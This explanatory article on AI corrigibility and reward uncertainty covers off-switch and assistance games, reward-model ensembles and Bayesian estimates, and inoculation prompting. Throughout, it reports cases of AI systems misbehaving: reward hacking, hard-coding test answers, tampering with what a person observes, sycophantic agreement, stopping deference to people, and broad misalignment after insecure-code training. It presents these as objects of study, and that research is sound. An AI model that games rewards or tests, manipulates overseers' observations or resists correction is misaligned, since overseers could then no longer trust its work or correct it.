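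Russell also objects that the paperclip AI could exist only if its designers had ruled out every goal that didn't involve paperclips. An AI that starts with a broad prior should never become certain of something so wrong, and if its final goal is only slightly wrong, people may still be far better off than without it. Yudkowsky replies that the AI can stop learning without being certain. It will stop when gathering more evidence isn't worth the effort, and he expects any learning rule we now know how to write to end up far from what people value. A perfect rule would make correction unnecessary, but it wouldn't make the AI let us correct a mistake in the rule.

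According to Astral Codex Ten, the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. A broad prior over goals isn't enough to prevent this, because the AI also needs the right observation model, which describes how people's behaviour relates to their goals. In inverse reward design, for example, a robot that overrates its designer's competence can become almost certain of a preference without any real evidence for it. A broad prior over observation models would make the AI less confident, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't tell from behaviour alone which model is right.

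A robot whose model of people is right should stop deferring to them when it knows better. Milli and colleagues accept this as a long-term aim, but recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, because their models of people will almost certainly be wrong. A robot's confidence when it stops deferring doesn't show that its model is good, since a robot with a bad model will be confident too.

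### Assistance games in practice

Many systems learn a reward function first and then maximise it. In an assistance game, the robot learns and acts under a single policy, so it can choose when to ask and what to do in the meantime. Garber and colleagues summarise a 2020 argument by Rohin Shah and colleagues that this makes assistance better than separate reward learning, because behaviour such as teaching and active learning emerges without special rules. Freedman and Gleave point out that the argument doesn't directly address whether the robot accepts correction.

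*AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games also remove the incentives to deceive that arise when developers train on human feedback. This claim seems too strong if the person sees only part of what is happening. Garber and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found an assistant can in that case have a reason to tamper with what the person observes, even though both want the same thing.

Computation has been another obstacle, because the early method for solving these games had to consider a number of actions that grew exponentially with the number of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor while still finding the best solution, and its method also works for people who aren't fully rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan,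 Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language model assistants that must decide whether to clarify a request. It describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language. The assistant's model of the user differs by design from the simulated user in the tests, which is more realistic than the conditions assumed in the off-switch theorems, though a clarifying question is much easier to accept than a shutdown.

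Designers can also make deference itself a goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives, including deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth. The task comes last, and no amount of success at it can outweigh the others. The paper proves that such an agent accepts correction in the partially observable game. For agents that act over many steps, it proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation, even if the agent has learned each objective with some error. The agent's deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about the task, so the agent has no reason to stop deferring once it has learned everything about the task. But the designers have to define deference correctly, a requirement the off-switch game was meant to avoid.

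It is also unclear whether the AI systems people build are uncertain about their goals in the way these models require. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most of them behave as though their goals were settled, in which case the off-switch theorems wouldn't apply. The paper acknowledges a competing view from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make accepting correction a stable habit. Such a system would accept correction whether or not it was uncertain about its goal.

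## What does reward uncertainty measure in language models, and does it reduce reward hacking?

Developers usually build language models without explicit probabilities over goals. When they do estimate uncertainty, they mostly estimate it for the reward model that scores the language model's answers. Most of these estimates measure how well the reward model has learned people's ratings. They can discourage a language model from giving answers unlike any that people rated, but they can't detect mistakes in the ratings themselves.

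### Training a reward model and optimising against it

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It assigns a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the logistic choice model with β = 1. If people choose one answer 73 percent of the time, its score should end up 1 higher than the other's.

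The developers then train the language model, π, to maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the language model before this stage, KL measures how far π has moved from it, and λ sets how strongly that distance is penalized. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the original model gives a good answer 90 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent of the time, but the reward model mistakenly scores the bad one 3 points higher. The trained model then gives the bad answer 69 percent of the time with λ = 1 and 98 percent of the time with λ = 0.5.

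### What a score can be wrong about

The network may have learned the ratings poorly, especially for answers unlike any in its training data. The raters may disagree with each other, in which case a single score can't describe them all. Or the ratings may not match what people want. For example, raters may favour answers that sound confident, see only part of the work, or judge a step by what they expect it to lead to.

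A poor fit to the ratings is like the household robot not knowing what its dust sensor would read in an unfamiliar room. Doubt about whether the ratings reflect what people want is like not knowing whether a room with a good reading is usable. Only the second is reliability uncertainty, because it concerns the link between the proxy and the true reward. Collecting more ratings improves the network's fit and shows more precisely how raters differ, but it doesn't remove biases the raters share.

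### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. If their scores for the same answer differ widely, the training data probably didn't determine that answer's score.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues combined the scores of several reward models by taking their average, their minimum, or their average minus a multiple of their variance. They found that the last two rules, which are more cautious, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and noted that the models can share failure modes.

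Training several large networks takes a lot of computation, so newer methods reuse most of a single network. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of these methods, including one that adds several small scoring networks to a single language model, one that trains several sets of small adjustments to the model's weights, and one that switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes.

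The fourth is a Bayesian reward model. The language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers z, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The method keeps a bell-curve posterior over the weights, which gives the score this uncertainty:

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = cI + Σ d dᵀ

Here d is the difference between the z vectors of the two answers in one training comparison, I is the identity matrix, and c sets how narrow the prior is. Suppose one of the numbers in z is the answer's length, c is 1, and 99 comparisons are between answers that differ only by one unit of length. The uncertainty about a unit of length is then 1/√100 = 0.1. A feature that never differed between the compared answers keeps its original uncertainty of 1, much as the lava weight keeps its prior in inverse reward design.

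H doesn't depend on which answers the raters chose. If every rater had chosen the other answer, each d would change sign but d dᵀ would stay the same, so the model would give the opposite scores with the same uncertainty.

The spread of scores in an ensemble can also overstate how much its models disagree, because adding 10 to all of a model's scores doesn't change any of its predicted choices. If one model scores two answers 0 and 1 and another scores them 10 and 11, their predictions are identical, but their scores for the second answer have a standard deviation of about 7. *RewardUQ* therefore recommends training each model to keep its scores centred on zero.

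The researchers trained the methods on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, starting from networks with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often each method was confidently right or confidently wrong about new comparisons. The Bayesian model did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small scoring networks beat it on one dataset. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that left the starting network unchanged did much better when it was already a reward model. The researchers chose not to test whether any of these methods prevents reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

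### Five models that agree and are wrong

Suppose users want correct answers, but the raters can't check them and tend to prefer long ones. Five reward models learn from the same ratings. We can compare their scores for a short correct answer, a long wrong answer, and a strange answer unlike any in the data, counting the short answer as 0:

| | Short and correct | Long and wrong | Strange |
|---|---|---|---|
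| Model 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1.0 | −1 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Model 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average minus variance | 0 | 0.98 | −4.5 |
| True value to users | 2 | 0 | −3 |

The average favours the strange answer. Both cautious rules reject it because the models disagree about it, and select the long wrong answer instead. That answer is worth 0 rather than −3, but none of the rules selects the answer worth 2. The five models agree about the long answer because they all learned accurately what the raters prefer. With more ratings from the same people, they would agree even more closely.

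Some developers ask people for more ratings where the models disagree, or send those cases to a stronger judge. This has the same limitation, since in this example they would recheck the strange answer but not the long wrong one. Retraining may not help either. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

### How large should the penalty be?

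Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of the 2023 rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can make the scores worse but pays a price for moving away from the distribution the reward models give. The resulting score is:

r̃ = −λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

When λ is very large, r̃ is the average score because the adversary can do almost nothing, and when λ is close to zero, r̃ is the minimum score. If the scores follow a bell curve, r̃ is their average minus their variance divided by 2λ. Hahami and colleagues use the same λ in the penalty for moving away from the original language model, so that developers don't have to choose a second number, but they note that the two values could differ.

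The table's variance penalty corresponds to λ = 0.5. The strange answer gets −0.26 under the exact formula. The bell-curve version gives it −4.5, which is lower than any of its five scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the bell-curve version for small ensembles because a single low score can strongly affect the exact formula. Neither is very precise, since a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71 percent.

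They also derive a formula with the opposite sign, λ log E[exp(r/λ)], from a standard way of treating reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference. This formula raises the strange answer's score from 2 to about 4.3. As with the robot tidying the desk and shelf, caution comes from the designer's choice of attitude to risk, not from uncertainty alone. Their paper reports no experiments.

### When raters want different things

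Suppose 60 percent of raters want brief answers and value answer A 1 point more than answer B. The other 40 percent want detail and value B 3 points more than A. The first group chooses A 73 percent of the time and the second chooses it 5 percent of the time, so A wins 46 percent of comparisons overall. An ordinary reward model will learn that B is better by about 0.17 points. With enough data, every member of an ensemble will learn this same difference, so the ensemble will show almost no uncertainty even though the raters disagree strongly.

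A model with a distribution over rater types keeps a separate reward function r_k for each type k, along with the share p_k of raters who belong to it:

P(A over B) = Σ p_k / (1 + exp(−(r_k(A) − r_k(B))))

The developers can't find the types if each rater judges only one pair, because the 46 percent could equally come from people who all find A and B about equally good. If each rater judges two similar pairs, 32 percent of raters should choose the brief answer both times with the two types, compared with 21 percent if everyone is nearly indifferent. The data must also preserve disagreement, but Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training turns a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference into the same label.

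A simpler approach is to predict an average score and a variance for each answer. This shows that people disagree about an answer, but not that the same people dislike both that answer and another.

Keeping the types separate is useful if the system can find out whom it is serving. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) considers users who give different weights to criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the best answer depends on the weights, a language model trained hard enough on one set of weights does worse on average than an ideal system that keeps a range of answers and chooses among them once it knows the user's weights.

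A rater type is only a pattern of choices. Raters who prefer detailed answers may want detail, or they may mistake detail for accuracy. The types represent different goals in the first case and a difference in reliability in the second. Developers have to decide which interpretation applies, because the choices look the same in both cases.

### Calibrating the reward model to its ratings

A reward model can predict a range of ratings instead of a single score. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use ratings set aside from training to adjust these ranges until they contain the actual rating 90 percent of the time. They then use the width of the range to decide how much an answer influences the language model.

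Their method modifies a common form of training that has the language model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their example, someone asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, a padded answer full of buzzwords scores 20, and the average of the four answers is 9. After the usual rescaling, the padded answer gets an advantage of 1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, so training makes the good answer less likely.

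Pan and colleagues multiply each advantage by S²/(S² + N²), where S² is the estimated variance of the real differences in the group and N² is the noise implied by the width of the answer's own range. If N is three times S, the advantage shrinks to a tenth of its size. This keeps the padded answer from dominating the update. However, the method still compares each answer with the plain average, so the good answer, with a score of 8 against an average of 9, has a negative advantage.

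To test the ranges, the researchers measured how much of the variation in ratings the scores explained for the half of the test answers with the narrowest ranges. The scores explained 54 percent on a dataset of helpfulness ratings, 79 percent on one of overall quality and 99 percent on one of safety. The best competing methods did almost as well, at 53, 77 and 96 percent. For a random half of the answers, scored by a model with no uncertainty estimate, the figures were 36, 56 and 85 percent.

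These results show that the model's uncertainty is lower for the ratings it predicts more accurately. Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they don't report training a language model on the scores, and they leave broader tests of this to future work. The adjustment also depends on answers resembling those in the original data, and reinforcement learning makes the language model's answers less like them. If raters consistently score padded answers too highly, the model will learn a narrow range around the wrong score.

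| Estimate | Network's fit to the ratings | Disagreement among raters | Whether ratings track what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Yes, where the models' errors differ | No | No |
| Bayesian reward model | Yes, for the weights it treats as uncertain | No | No |
| Predicted range of ratings | Only in part | Yes | No |
| Distribution over rater types | Only if the method also tracks uncertainty about the types | Yes | Only if someone knows which type to trust |

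### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines a measure of the network's uncertainty with a measure of disagreement among raters. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value, and three simulated annotators rate the reward. With the settings in the experiments, the agent chooses the action with the highest:

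J = μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

Here μ is the average of the five value estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. If all five estimates for an action are 4 and the annotators' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25, the action's score falls to about 1.8. With the same standard deviations, an estimated value of −4 would rise to about −1.8, so uncertainty would make a bad action look better.

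The main tests used simple grids in which reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.1. Some squares are traps, which give an observed reward of 4 but are bad according to the true reward. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, an ordinary agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, while Singha's agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6 percent fewer. Three established methods that make agents more conservative did no better than the ordinary agent.

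On a smaller grid with one trap, Singha tested the parts separately:

| Version | Mean trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 16.2 |
| Measures both uncertainties but doesn't use them | 13.5 |
| Discounts for disagreement among annotators | 9 |
| Discounts for disagreement among value estimates | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

In a simulated walking task, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, apparently by exploiting the simulator's physics. Singha's agent stayed near 110, the return of a reference policy trained to walk steadily.

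The grid results are weaker evidence than they look, because the simulation made disagreement a reliable sign of a trap. One annotator's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else. According to the appendix, all three annotators' ratings were centred on the true reward. If so, an agent could have avoided the traps by averaging the ratings. Real raters who like long wrong answers would be wrong on average and might agree with each other. Singha's method assumes that the proxy's error is limited by the amount of uncertainty, which fails for the five reward models that agree.

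Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Another table lists 10 trap visits for Singha's agent on the same 10 × 10 grid, not 274. On the small grid, the agent's true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would earn by walking for all 40 steps without reaching the goal, but its observed return of 9.1 suggests that it did reach the goal. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between those two returns, but the actual gap is 13.1. Singha didn't test the method on a language model.

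### A reward that is partly spurious

Gans represents the reliability of the ratings directly. The learned reward for an answer z to a prompt x is:

r(x, z) = α q(x, z) + (1 − α) s(x, z)

The true part, q, is the probability that the answer is acceptable. The spurious part, s, is something else that raters reward, such as length. The weight α is 1 if the learned reward is exactly right and 0 if it is entirely spurious.

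Suppose α is 0.8. An ordinary answer has q = 0.9 and s = 0, so its reward is 0.72. A very long answer has q = 0.1 and s = 4, so its reward is 0.88. The language model initially gives the long answer 1 percent of the time. As the price λ of moving away from the original model falls, the long answer takes over:

| λ | Share of long answers | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.74 |
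| 0.02 | 97% | 0.13 |

Gans proves the general formula behind this effect and suggests using a larger λ when developers can't be sure of the reward.

In this model α is a fixed number, so the system has no uncertainty about it. A designer could add some by having the system assign probabilities to different values of α. Suppose it assigns equal probability to 1 and 0.8, and can measure s. If α is 1, the true quality of each answer equals its reward, 0.88 for the long answer and 0.72 for the ordinary one. If α is 0.8, solving the equation for q gives 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are 0.49 for the long answer and 0.81 for the ordinary one, so the system chooses the ordinary answer, even without an extra penalty for risk. It would choose the long answer only if it assigned a probability of more than 83 percent to α being 1.

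This system can be uncertain about a score even when all five reward models agree on it. When it learns that one long answer was bad, it can also lower its estimate of every other long answer. But someone has to suspect length first and supply the probabilities for α, because the learned rewards are consistent with either value of α.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers can also change what they tell the language model about its task. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) train a model on flawed examples but add an instruction asking for the flaw to each prompt. They then test the model without the instruction.

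In the main experiment on inoculation prompting, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. Ordinary training taught the model to do the same with new problems. Inoculation prompting added an instruction to each training prompt, such as one to write code that works only on the provided test and fails on other inputs. The resulting model hard-coded fewer answers and solved more problems correctly than the ordinarily trained model. With two of the four instructions tested, it also did better than before training.

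The researchers tried the technique on three other problems:

| What the training data taught by mistake | What the instruction did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance are positive | Asked for higher scores for those reviews | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| The user's solution to a maths problem is always right | Told the model that the user was right | Most such instructions reduced agreement with wrong solutions |
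| Persuasive replies are rude | Asked for a mean or harassing reply | Four of the five instructions made replies less harassing than a safety instruction added only at test time |

Instructions that strongly produced the bad behaviour before training usually prevented it best afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. One possible reason is that training changes a model less when the prompt already makes the example likely. For instance, if the instruction raises the probability of a hard-coded solution from 1 percent to 50 percent, the initial training loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. This can't be the whole explanation, because none of the instructions made the 7-billion-parameter model hard-code answers before training, yet they still worked.

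A model that passes ordinary tests after inoculation may still misbehave in other situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied training data that makes models behave badly well beyond the original task. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice. Inoculation prompts prevented this broader misbehavior on standard questions, but it returned when the test prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the test prompt was harmless or meant the opposite.

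Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions. The figure rose to 22.3 percent when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code.

Training a model on its own answers or including written reasoning in the examples reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. These conditions resemble reinforcement learning, where a model normally learns from its own answers and often reasons first. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, but both papers tested it only in supervised training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a version of the technique meant to narrow the range of prompts that bring the behaviour back.

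### Does the prompt change what the model believes?

An inoculation prompt might give a language model reliability uncertainty by teaching it that the training signal doesn't match what people want. Wichers and colleagues describe it differently, as changing the instructions to fit the flawed signal instead of changing the signal to fit the task. In the notation of the dust sensor, the prompt changes the model's given goal θ so that the signal x is correct for that goal. A programmer who asks for code that passes one test and fails the others has no reason to object to hard-coding. The model can learn to follow this request without learning anything about how far to trust a grader.

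Beliefs about the signal do not easily explain some of the results. In the maths experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was, though both instructions convey the same information. If the model had learned when its signal was unreliable, a prompt with the opposite meaning should also make it behave better. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, however, such prompts could bring the bad behaviour back. This suggests that the model partly learned to associate the behaviour with a type of prompt.

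Unrelated instructions, such as not to write any code in C#, worked much worse, so the model must be using some of the prompt's description of the behaviour. But asking for a behaviour is different from giving information about a grader, and supervised training has no reward for the model to have beliefs about.

Language models can form beliefs about their grader. Højmark and colleagues changed what OpenAI's o3 believed about its grader by training it on invented documents, and this changed the model's behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored.

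An experiment could separate the two explanations by training two copies of a model with different prompts. The first copy would be asked to hard-code answers. The second would be told only that the grader accepts hard-coded answers but the user wants a general solution, which describes an unreliable signal and leaves the goal unchanged. If the model has learned to distrust the signal, the second copy should write general solutions when it is later tested with a grader that has a different flaw, even if the prompt is very different from the one used in training.
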